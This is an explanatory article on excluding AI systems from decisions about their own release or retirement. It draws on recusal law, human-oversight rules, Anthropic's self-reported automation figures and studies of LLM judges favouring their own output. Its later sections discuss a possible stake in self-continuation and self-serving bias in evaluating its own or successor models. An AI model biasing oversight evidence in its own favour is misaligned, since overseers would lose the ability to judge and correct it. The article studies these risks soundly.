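# Human decisions about AI systems made without the system's involvement

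## What does it mean to keep an AI system out of a decision?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) must decide whether to release a particular system to the public, restrict what it can do, stop it or retire it. AI systems also do much of the work behind these decisions. They write software, run tests, summarise results and draft advice, so people can end up judging a system on material that the system itself produced. One response is exclusion, which means keeping the system out of some or all of the work that goes into a decision about it. Courts and company boards have long had similar rules for people with a personal interest in an outcome.

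For example, a company has trained a new model and must decide whether to release it. An earlier version of the model wrote the code for the safety tests, condensed several thousand test records into a four-page summary, and drafted a recommendation to release the new model. Five executives read both documents, ask some questions and vote. The system this decision concerns is the new model, along with its copies and closely related models. These include the earlier version, because two versions of one model usually share training data and methods and may share flaws.

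The example doesn't depend on the earlier version misleading anyone. The summary may be accurate and the recommendation sound, but the executives have no independent way to tell. If the test code didn't check for some kind of failure, that failure won't appear in the results or in anything written from them.

### The five parts a system can play

An AI system can supply evidence for a decision, advise on it, make it, relay messages between the people involved, or carry out what they decide. Keeping the system out of one of these roles does not keep it out of the others.

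In the release example, the evidence consists of the test code, the results and the summary. To keep the earlier version out of producing this evidence, the company would need people or an unrelated system to write the tests and read the records. This is the expensive kind of exclusion, because most of the labour goes into the evidence. It is also the only kind that could reveal a failure the original tests missed.

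The executives lose much less by excluding the earlier version from advising. Someone deletes the recommendation, and the executives work out for themselves what the results imply. But evidence and advice can be hard to separate. A summary that opens with two hundred passed tests and leaves one serious failure to the last page influences its readers' decision even without a recommendation.

Formally, the earlier version has no part in the decision, because the executives vote. But a company can give it one almost without noticing. Suppose the company's release software publishes any model whose safety score passes a threshold, and the earlier version computes the score. Then the earlier version in effect decides whether a model is released, and keeping it out of the decision would mean restoring a human vote.

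An AI system's role in handling messages is easy to overlook. Suppose an assistant built on the earlier version sorts the executives' email and takes the minutes, and a worried engineer's six-paragraph objection reaches them as one line in a digest. Keeping the system out would mean giving the engineer a separate channel to the executives that the system cannot read, alter or interrupt, such as a meeting in a room without the assistant.

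The last part is carrying out the decision after the vote. If the company has handed its deployment work to an agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools), that agent changes the settings that give customers access to the new model or block it. Excluding the system from this part means an engineer makes the change and confirms it. This matters more when the executives have voted against release, because they need to know that the refusal took effect.

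### A scale of exclusion

The parts can combine in many ways, but most arrangements fall somewhere near one of six points.

| Degree of exclusion | What the system concerned still does | In the release example |
|---|---|---|
| Full participation | All five parts | The earlier version tests the new model and releases it if the score passes a threshold |
| Human approval | Everything except deciding | The executives vote on the summary and recommendation |
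| No advice | Supplies evidence, carries messages, carries out the decision | The executives see the results without a recommendation |
| A hearing only | Answers questions that people put to it | Other people and tools do the testing; the earlier version comments on the findings, and its comments carry its name |
| Full exclusion | Nothing, though news of the decision may reach it | Staff test, write, meet and act without any version of the model |
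| Undisclosed decision | Nothing, and people keep the decision itself from it | As above, with plans and minutes on a separate channel until the company has acted |

The order is only rough. A company could sensibly welcome advice from a system and still keep that system away from the deployment settings, and the table has no row for this arrangement. The step from full exclusion to an undisclosed decision also differs in kind from the others because it concerns what information reaches the system. If a model receives no information about a pending decision, its behaviour in the meantime cannot depend on that information. However, the company then cannot ask the model about the decision, and everyone involved has to work without tools they may use all day.

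Full participation is probably fine for many decisions about an AI system, such as which of two bug fixes to apply. The earlier version may know the test code better than anyone on the staff, and each step down the table makes less of that knowledge available.

### How this differs from a human in the loop

Safety policies often promise a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve what an AI system proposes or can override it. This gives the person the final say, but everything they read when deciding may still come from that system.

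In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model human involvement using the oracle machine from computability theory, the mathematical study of what a procedure can compute. An oracle machine runs like an ordinary program except that at certain points it writes some text on a tape, an outside source replaces the text with an answer, and the machine continues from there. In their model the outside source is a person. They count a query to the person as "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results.

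Chiodo and colleagues use this to distinguish three main types of arrangement. In trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or halt it. In an endpoint action, it makes exactly one query, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. An involved interaction has more than one real query, with no fixed limit on the number. They give the example of a driver using a route planner, who might accept or reject a single route, pick from several, or work through times and stops with the planner from the beginning. They think involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, partly because each query gives the person a glimpse of what the machine is doing.

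The executives could fit any of the three types. They might only be able to block the release, or they might choose among full release, limited release and delay, or spend a month sending questions back to the earlier version. In every case the earlier version writes *w*. Suppose a safe model and a dangerous one would both have led to the same summary, because the tests did not cover the difference between them. Then *w* and *f*(*w*) are the same, and the executives will give the same answer for both models, however carefully they read and however much power they have. Exclusion from evidence concerns where *w* comes from, so it is separate from the three types, which describe how much the person's answer can change.

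Real executives are not limited to *w*, because they have experience and can call an engineer. Chiodo and colleagues partly allow for this, since their model includes human interventions that the machine did not request. But an executive who calls an engineer is consulting a source outside the system in question, which already excludes the system to a small degree. The problem also differs from automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when checking it themselves would have shown it to be wrong. Here the executives could check every line of the summary against the test results and find nothing wrong.

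The company could also exclude its model without putting a human in the loop. It could shut out every version of the model and leave the release decision to an unrelated model from another developer. Few people would recommend that, but it shows that excluding a model and having a human in the loop can each happen without the other.

### Recusal and the right to be heard

The nearest legal idea is recusal, the rule that someone with an interest in a decision withdraws from making it. It rests on the old common law principle that nobody may be a judge in their own cause (*nemo judex in causa sua*). In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a decree that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had made in favour of a canal company in which he held shares. His interest was enough to disqualify him, even though the other judges did not believe that the shares had influenced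 him.

English courts have applied the idea to people who only assist the judge. In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), magistrates convicted a motorist after withdrawing with their clerk to consider the case. The clerk's law firm was acting against the motorist in a claim over the same accident. The magistrates had not consulted the clerk, and he had kept silent about the case, but the High Court quashed the conviction because of how the arrangement looked. In terms of the five parts, the court objected to an interested person being in the position of adviser, regardless of whether he gave any advice.

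A companion rule, *audi alteram partem* ("hear the other side"), protects the person a decision affects. In *Cooper v Wandsworth Board of Works* (1863), a local board had demolished a half-built house because the builder had not given proper notice of the work, and the court held that the board should have heard him first. Together, the two rules bar interested parties from judging but let them give evidence and argue. The judge knows whose evidence it is, and the other side can contradict it. This is close to the "hearing only" row in the table. An AI system has no legal standing to demand a hearing, so the case for giving it one has to rest on accuracy. Its account of why a test failed may contain something that nobody else noticed.

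In *Should AI Learn When to Recuse Itself?*, the blogger elmerdata doubts that recusal carries over cleanly from human reviewers to AI systems. Recusal works among human reviewers because conflicts of interest fall unevenly. If one reviewer has written papers with the applicant, the panel can continue with reviewers who have not. Replacing one copy of a model with another may change nothing, since both have the same training. A rule that relies on the system to announce its own conflict is weak because the conflict could keep the system from announcing it. Elmerdata would rather have people list the sensitive classes of decision before anyone consults a model. The company in the example might list "release, restriction or retirement of any model in this family".

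elmerdata also mentions the American rule of necessity, under which a judge with a conflict may hear a case if no judge without one exists. It then matters all the more that the judge gives written reasons and that someone can review them. This is a blogger's argument by analogy and nobody has tested it, but it helps to locate the difficulty. The executives cannot plead necessity over the decision itself, since five people are available to make it. They might plead it over the evidence, if the test records run to more pages than the staff could ever read.

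Company law has an example of partial exclusion. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires a listed company's outside directors, those who are not its managers, to meet regularly without management. The exchange gave two reasons in a filing that the US securities regulator, the SEC, published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2003). One was open discussion. The other was that a regular schedule prevents the "negative inference" that calling such a meeting would invite if directors met alone only when something was wrong. NYSE boards must hold at least one such session a year and boards on the Nasdaq exchange at least two, according to *Executive Sessions* (2024), a guide from NACD, an association of company directors.

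The sessions exclude managers from one conversation, but managers still run the company and can address the board at its other meetings. The exchange's rules go further on the chief executive's pay. Under the Listed Company Manual of the NYSE (2026), only independent directors may sit on the pay committee, and the committee can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Those advisers need not be independent of management, but before choosing them the committee must consider six factors that bear on their independence, such as the fees they earn from the company and any shares they hold in it.

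An AI company could easily copy this timetable by holding a monthly meeting with its assistant switched off. A regular schedule would keep the office from inferring that executives are worried about the model, which everyone could infer if executives switched the assistant off only when they were worried. The exchange's filing gives reasons for such meetings but does not measure whether they lead to better decisions.

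### How much of Anthropic's work Claude already does

The release example is close to how at least one developer works. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, uses Claude to help build later versions, and in 2026 it published several self-reported figures about this.

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reported that the figure for September was more than 90% of contributions, citing the company's filing for a stock market listing. The two figures are not directly comparable. The May figure counts lines of code that reached production, whereas the filing does not define a "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude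 escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out. Anthropic also warns in the filing that outsiders have not verified several of its operating metrics.

Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The rating uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (the AI system works with no human in the loop), according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" means AL4, where the system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic placed none of the work at AL5. It derived the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its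 AI R&D work*. Outsiders have little evidence to compare with such figures. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes evidence on the automation of AI research as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

Even allowing generously for all this, Claude plainly helps produce a large share of the evidence about Claude. According to Business Standard, the listing filing includes evaluations and safety audits in the work that Claude increasingly automates. A Claude reviewer reads each proposed code change before it can merge. A Claude judge did the scoring behind Anthropic's report that Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May. None of this shows that Claude drafted a recommendation to release its own successor, so that part of the example goes beyond the published figures.

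Judging by the same sources, exclusion would probably be hard to arrange at short notice. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and a monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of their activity each week for further automated review. Mint reported that about 50 of those a week went on to a person. Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck. If a company in that position wanted people to gather the evidence for a release decision themselves, it would be giving more reading to staff who already cannot keep up with what the model writes.

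## Which decisions do laws and institutions already reserve for people?

None of the main rules that reserve decisions for people requires an AI company to keep a model out of a decision about that model. Legislatures and agencies wrote them for other decisions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, acting on a face match, refusing a loan, firing a worker, scoring a grant application or deciding a court case. But they had to choose which part of each decision a person must handle, and an AI company would face the same choice. Most reserved the last step for a person and let AI systems supply evidence and advice. A few bans on AI in peer review and judging keep it out of the deliberation.

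| Rule | What people must do themselves | Who must act | How compliance is shown | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | Decide to use them | Not specified | No mechanism | A political statement from 2024; a vaguer spoken understanding followed in November 2026 |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | Carry out a presidential order to use nuclear weapons | Not specified beyond the President | No reporting duty in the section | Enacted, as a statement of policy |
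| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Hold the power to disregard or stop the system; confirm each remote biometric match | Trained overseers; two people for a biometric match | Technical documents and logs | Enacted; duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take part in decisions with serious effects | Someone at the organisation with authority to change the result | Complaints to regulators and courts | Has applied since 2018 |
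| California firing law | Decide to fire | The employer | A manager who made the decision | Enacted in September 2026 |
| US National Institutes of Health ban | Analyse the application and write the critique | The reviewer | A signed agreement | Dates from 2023 |
| Court rules on judges' use of AI | From full responsibility for the judgment to all of the reasoning | The judge | Sometimes a log of AI use, often nothing | Varies by court |

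### Nuclear weapons

US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before.

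The statement with China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still analyze the satellite data, report that an attack was under way and recommend a response. A president who then had a few minutes to decide would be exercising human control, at least formally. The Biden administration had made a broader commitment for US forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which kept a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the evidence and advice the president receives, which the statement with China does not address.

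Congress enacted a different version the following month. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, lists it as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. In it, Congress says that AI could strengthen early warning networks and improve planning, provided that people take care not to expose the weapons to new risks. It also sets a policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether in how the weapons function, how forces validate messages from command authorities, or the principle that carrying out a presidential decision requires "positive human actions".

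Section 1638 therefore protects two of the five parts a system can play in a decision, the messages and the carrying out, and encourages AI in a third, the evidence. Someone worried about a misleading summary would want almost the reverse, but the arrangement makes sense if the main fear is a false order or an accidental launch. The section contains no penalty and no duty to report, so an outsider would struggle to show that anyone had broken it.

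The UN General Assembly's resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), covers more than the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Its first demand, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), is for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that contain AI. These systems carry information and orders to and from the forces. The Assembly adopted the resolution in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents included France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

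Those are six of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons or are believed to have them. Most of the governments that would have to change their systems therefore refused this particular demand, and Assembly resolutions do not bind anyone. Voting against the resolution did not imply support for automated launch, since the United States had already made its own commitments. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, attributes the resolution's limits to rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

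Governments kept repeating the principle through 2026. At a UN exchange in Geneva in June, numerous participants insisted that people must make nuclear decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Many also warned that military AI speeds up combat decisions and leaves less time for informed judgement, which is a reason to doubt that reserving the final decision for people is enough. In October, India told the General Assembly that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In December, at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on those states to ensure human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to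 ensure human control of all weapons*.

The latest US–China step is broader in scope but less binding. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Bessent also said that AI should not independently authorise major military operations, a much narrower category than "any military decisions". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two countries did agree in September to set up a channel for AI-related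 incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, which might at least give either side a way to raise a complaint.

The US Department of Defense has a looser standard for autonomous weapons generally, but backs it with more procedure. Its Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a congressional researcher's reading of that phrase, under which a person can assess the area and deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. Senior officials must normally approve such a weapon before development and again before use. If the department waives this review, it must notify the defence committees of Congress in writing within 30 days and give its reasons. In June 2026 Trump ordered the department to update the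 directive within 90 days. The House draft of the next defence act would require procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating the use of force.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires that people be able to intervene in systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applicants or assess credit. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse their output. Overseers must also be able to halt a system safely with a stop button or similar procedure. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

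Nobody has to use these powers in an ordinary case. An overseer who accepts ten thousand outputs in a row may be complying fully with Article 14, if the outputs looked right and the stop button worked. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) records that the European Parliament had wanted to discourage human interference where it would increase risks or harm performance. The final article has no such exception.

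The power to stop a system comes closer than most of these rules to excluding the system from the decision, because halting a system is a decision about it. But the overseer may have only the system's own display to rely on. Laux observed that the original proposal did not specify whether, or how much, people could use AI to help them oversee AI. The enacted article does not specify this either. A company could arguably comply even if its overseer relies on the system's own account of its errors.

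Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a police database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. People must therefore check the evidence every time, as well as decide whether to act on it. The system's logs must record who verified the match, so an inspector can check.

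The two people who check a match already know that the system has proposed it, so neither records an independent judgement before seeing the output. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the most likely uses of the technology.

Compliance with the rest of Article 14 depends largely on paperwork. The developer documents the oversight measures before selling the system, and regulators can inspect the documents and impose fines. These requirements are not yet binding. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring and biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on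 AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still fully automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

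The word "solely" greatly narrows the article. Laux gives the example of a university that uses software to recommend which students to admit. If an employee makes the final choice, the decision falls outside Article 22. If nominal involvement is enough, the employee could approve every recommendation without reading it. European data protection authorities have tried to close this gap by advising that oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture".

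In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that rules of this kind reward companies for claiming that a human is in the loop without explaining what the human does. They call this practice "humanwashing", after greenwashing. They point to a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, that would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. They do not measure how often companies act on this incentive.

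SCHUFA, a German credit agency, computed scores that banks used to decide on loans. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court considered where the score came from as well as who made the final decision. By the same reasoning, executives who vote according to a safety score would not have made the decision entirely by themselves.

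Similarly, a California law of September 2026 prohibits employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. An employer therefore needs a manager to make the decision, but the ban cannot by itself ensure that the manager considers anything besides the system's recommendation.

An earlier California bill, SB 7, would have required a human reviewer to collect and consider other evidence when an employer relied mainly on a system's output to discipline or fire someone. This evidence could include managers' evaluations, personnel files and interviews with witnesses. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025 because he thought its restrictions were too broad. Its evidence requirement is still one of the better models for an AI company, because it would have required the reviewer to find evidence that the system had not produced.

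### Peer review and the courts

Since June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, has barred its outside reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or formulate critiques of them. A reviewer who pastes an application into a chatbot to get a first draft of the critique breaks the rule, even if they then rewrite every sentence.

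Reviewers score and criticise applications, and NIH officials decide which ones to fund. The ban therefore applies to people who advise, whereas most other rules concern the person who finally decides or acts. It bars reviewers from using AI to read applications, weigh their merits or write critiques.

NIH's rule against reviewers using AI tools to assess applications is more useful as an example of excluding AI than as an argument for it, because NIH's reason was confidentiality. Applications contain unpublished ideas, and reviewers cannot know where a commercial tool will send or store the text. NIH could address that concern by running a model on its own computers, without settling whether the model judges applications well. Reviewers sign an agreement to comply, but NIH has little way to check what they do at home.

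Courts differ on how judges may use AI. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in effect since January 2025, allows judges to use AI and holds them responsible for their decisions whatever tools they use. Guidance for judges in England and Wales accepts AI for summarising text but recommends against using it for legal research or analysis. In India, the Kerala High Court told its district judges in July 2025 that they may not use AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. Kerala's courts must also record each use of an AI tool and how people checked the result, so that the High Court can inspect the records.

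In 2025, US federal judges Julien Neals and Henry Wingate withdrew error-filled orders and later told a senator that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI in drafting them. Each judge had formally made the decision, but a rule addressed only to judges would not have covered the staff who used AI. The clerk was a similar weak point for the English magistrates in the *Sussex Justices* case.

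### Can the people in charge really oversee the system?

Many rules that reserve the final decision for a person assume that the person can catch the system's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that make this assumption. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means. Others set stricter requirements, such as a Washington State law that allows some government uses of facial recognition only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". Green concludes from research on people working with algorithms that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require.

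His larger complaint is that an oversight rule gives the public a false sense of security and shifts responsibility to someone with little power over the software. Suppose a welfare agency wants software that often makes mistakes. Under the rule, the agency can make the software acceptable by promising that an official will check each result, instead of having to defend the software itself. If the official then misses an error, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

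Green wants government agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision at all, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. An agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved its case. He does not want governments to ban algorithms or to rely on them without human oversight. Applied to an AI company, his proposal would mean testing whether executives can spot a bad safety summary before relying on them to do it.

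The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has similar doubts. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. The two about the technology are that a system will only meet the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand control to a person when it meets something unusual. The three about the overseers are that they know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

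The other seven concern people and systems working together. Organisations assume that:

- automation does not influence human judgement;
- a decision is not automated if a person supervises the system;
- the overseer has real authority to decide;
- people and machines do better together than apart;
- the overseer has workable ways to override the system;
- explanations of a system's output improve oversight;
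- oversight can make up for a system's faults.

The EDPS illustrates each assumption with a case. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used a system that compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but their targets rewarded volume, and many notices went out without a proper check.

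Executives deciding whether to release a model are better placed than either group because they have the authority to refuse, can take weeks, and face one decision rather than the hundreds a job adviser faces. Laux also notes that researchers still dispute how strong the evidence on over-reliance is. Green's finding about job advisers therefore does not automatically apply to executives. But even with authority and time, executives may still assume that automation leaves human judgement unchanged, or be reassured by a clear explanation. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when people rely heavily on its recommendations. A company that followed this advice would judge its release process more by the quality of the model's summary than by who votes.

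There is a case for oversight duties even if people miss most errors. Laux lists accountability, legitimacy and dignity among the reasons for them, alongside accuracy. A court can question an official under oath, and an employer can discipline or dismiss one, but neither can do this to software. Someone refused a loan also benefits from the right to put their case to a person, even if that person overturns few refusals. A refusal with a name and reasons attached is easier to take to a regulator or a judge. Green himself cites the philosophical view that justice in individual cases requires human judgement where ethics and context matter, as well as findings that people regard algorithmic decisions as less fair.

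This is a good argument for appeals. A reviewer hearing an appeal sees a small number of disputed cases and has the complainant's side as well as the system's output. Laux distinguishes people who take part in making a decision from people who correct it afterwards. Correcting decisions looks more manageable, although he warns that incompetence and bad incentives can affect both groups.

The argument is weaker as a way of assigning responsibility, because the wrong person can be held responsible. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS recounts that US investigators criticised both the driver for being distracted and Uber for not doing enough to keep her attentive. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

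Holding people responsible is fairer, and probably more useful, when they had the power to change the system. Laux would build distrust of overseers into the institution by requiring them to give reasons, decide collectively and serve limited terms, and by letting courts review their actions. An AI company could apply much of this to its executives. Someone harmed by a released model was not a party to the release decision, so a right of appeal like the one in the GDPR would not help them much. Executives who are answerable have a good reason to ask for evidence from outside the model, but someone still has to produce it.

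## Do AI systems have a stake in decisions about themselves?

Applying recusal to an AI system assumes that the system has something like an interest in the outcome. A stake here means a tie between a system and one outcome, whether or not the system wants anything in the human sense. Two claims could establish a stake. The structural claim is that training and commercial selection reward systems that stay in use, and a decision about a system's future affects whether it does. The behavioural claim is that systems favour themselves when people ask them to judge. Either claim could be true without the other, just as a judge who owns shares in a company may still rule fairly on it.

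### The structural claim

elmerdata makes the structural argument with the example of an AI system that interviews job applicants, scores them and recommends whom to hire. Suppose one applicant would join the team that chooses which AI products the employer buys. The hiring decision could then affect whether the interviewing system stays in use, and its training and selection rewarded continued use. Institutions disqualify people in that position without first working out what they privately intend, as the House of Lords did over Lord Cottenham's canal shares.

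The argument doesn't require a model to have goals. During training, a developer adjusts a model to produce more of the answers that score well. Later, the developer keeps offering the models that customers use and drops the ones they don't. Over several generations, traits that helped earlier models stay in use should become more common. Supermarket tomatoes survive long lorry journeys for a similar reason, though tomatoes have no goals.

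The comparison with Lord Cottenham is weaker than it looks. He stood to receive dividends, whereas a finished model receives nothing if the company keeps it running. Selection also acts mostly on ordinary work such as writing code and answering questions, so a trait that pleases customers, such as agreeableness, might not affect a model's judgment about its own retirement. Developers can also counteract any such effect by training models to accept replacement.

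The structural claim also leaves the direction of any bias open. In the release example, the new model might put the earlier version out of service, but it would also continue the same family of models, so one could predict that the earlier version would resist the release or that it would welcome it. Recusal has the advantage of not needing a prediction, because it removes the interested party in either case.

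By the same standard, executives who own shares in the company have a much clearer stake than the model does. A company that excluded its model for having an interest would have to explain why those executives could still vote. It could answer that the executives can be held accountable for their votes, but that argument concerns responsibility and doesn't remove their conflict of interest.

### Models that grade their own answers

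Developers often use a model as a judge to score or compare other models' output. Anthropic, for example, used a Claude judge to score Claude's coding. Most of the behavioural evidence comes from experiments on this practice and concerns self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others.

In early work, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles from two collections, 1,000 from each. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. For any two models, each model's average confidence in its own summaries added up to more than 100%. The total would have been exactly 100% if the two had agreed about which summaries were better.

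GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained models to recognize their own text better, the models' preference for that text rose roughly in proportion. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference, but acknowledged that a correlation could not prove it. They used "self" to mean only that the same underlying model had written and judged the text, and did not claim that the model had any notion of itself.

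A model might also prefer its own work because the work is better. To test this, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with answers they could check: 500 maths problems, multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and programming exercises. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Much of the self-preference was justified. When the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own maths answer and only one of the two answers was correct, the chosen answer was correct at least 95% of the time.

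But when Qwen2.5-72B was the judge and had got a maths problem wrong while the other model had got it right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time, compared with 73% on general knowledge questions. Such cases are rare because a strong model gets few of these problems wrong, but they are the ones in which a company most needs the judge to detect an error.

There is a duller explanation for those figures. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, whoever wrote the wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model, and keeping the better rival answer the same. Their measure of bias is a subtraction:

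bias = (probability that the judge votes for its own inferior answer) − (probability that it votes for another model's inferior answer)

They reran four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, a judge's general difficulty with the question accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported. The remainder varied a lot:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Bias left after the subtraction | Inferior answers tested |
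|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended instructions | 43.5% | 22.9 points | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | 0.3 points | 145 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 points | 59 |

(Chen and colleagues counted final verdicts, while these figures average the probability that the judge gave to each option, so the two sets do not match exactly.)

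GPT-4's negative score means that it voted for its own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior ones. This is striking because the summaries came from one of the collections that Panickssery and colleagues had used. However, another model, GPT-5, judged which summaries were inferior, so this result is less secure than the maths results. The remaining bias was generally greater in larger models. On open-ended instructions, it rose from none in Qwen models with 3 billion parameters or fewer to about 12 points in the 32-billion-parameter model.

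More recent models still rank their own work higher than other models do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 620 questions from practising doctors to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places above the mean rank the other seven gave it. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for the smallest Qwen model. It was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.5 to 0.6 places.

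Claude Opus 5's gap of 0.97 was close to the maximum possible, though it looks moderate, because the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average and Opus 5 ranked them first almost every time. A rank-based measure cannot detect much bias in the best model of a group.

Ansari and colleagues had not finished checking the rankings against doctors' opinions, so GPT-5.6 Sol may sometimes have been right when the other judges were wrong. They also did not run the control that Roytburg and colleagues used. A model that prefers long answers, for instance, will tend both to write them and to reward them. Whether this is taste or favouritism matters little to someone relying on the ranking, because either one tilts it towards the judge's own work.

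If similar taste is part of the cause, related models should favour one another too. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 9,312 judgments by older Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models, none of which judged its own answers. An answer gained between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points of support when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it, measured per word fragment. Accounting for this predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

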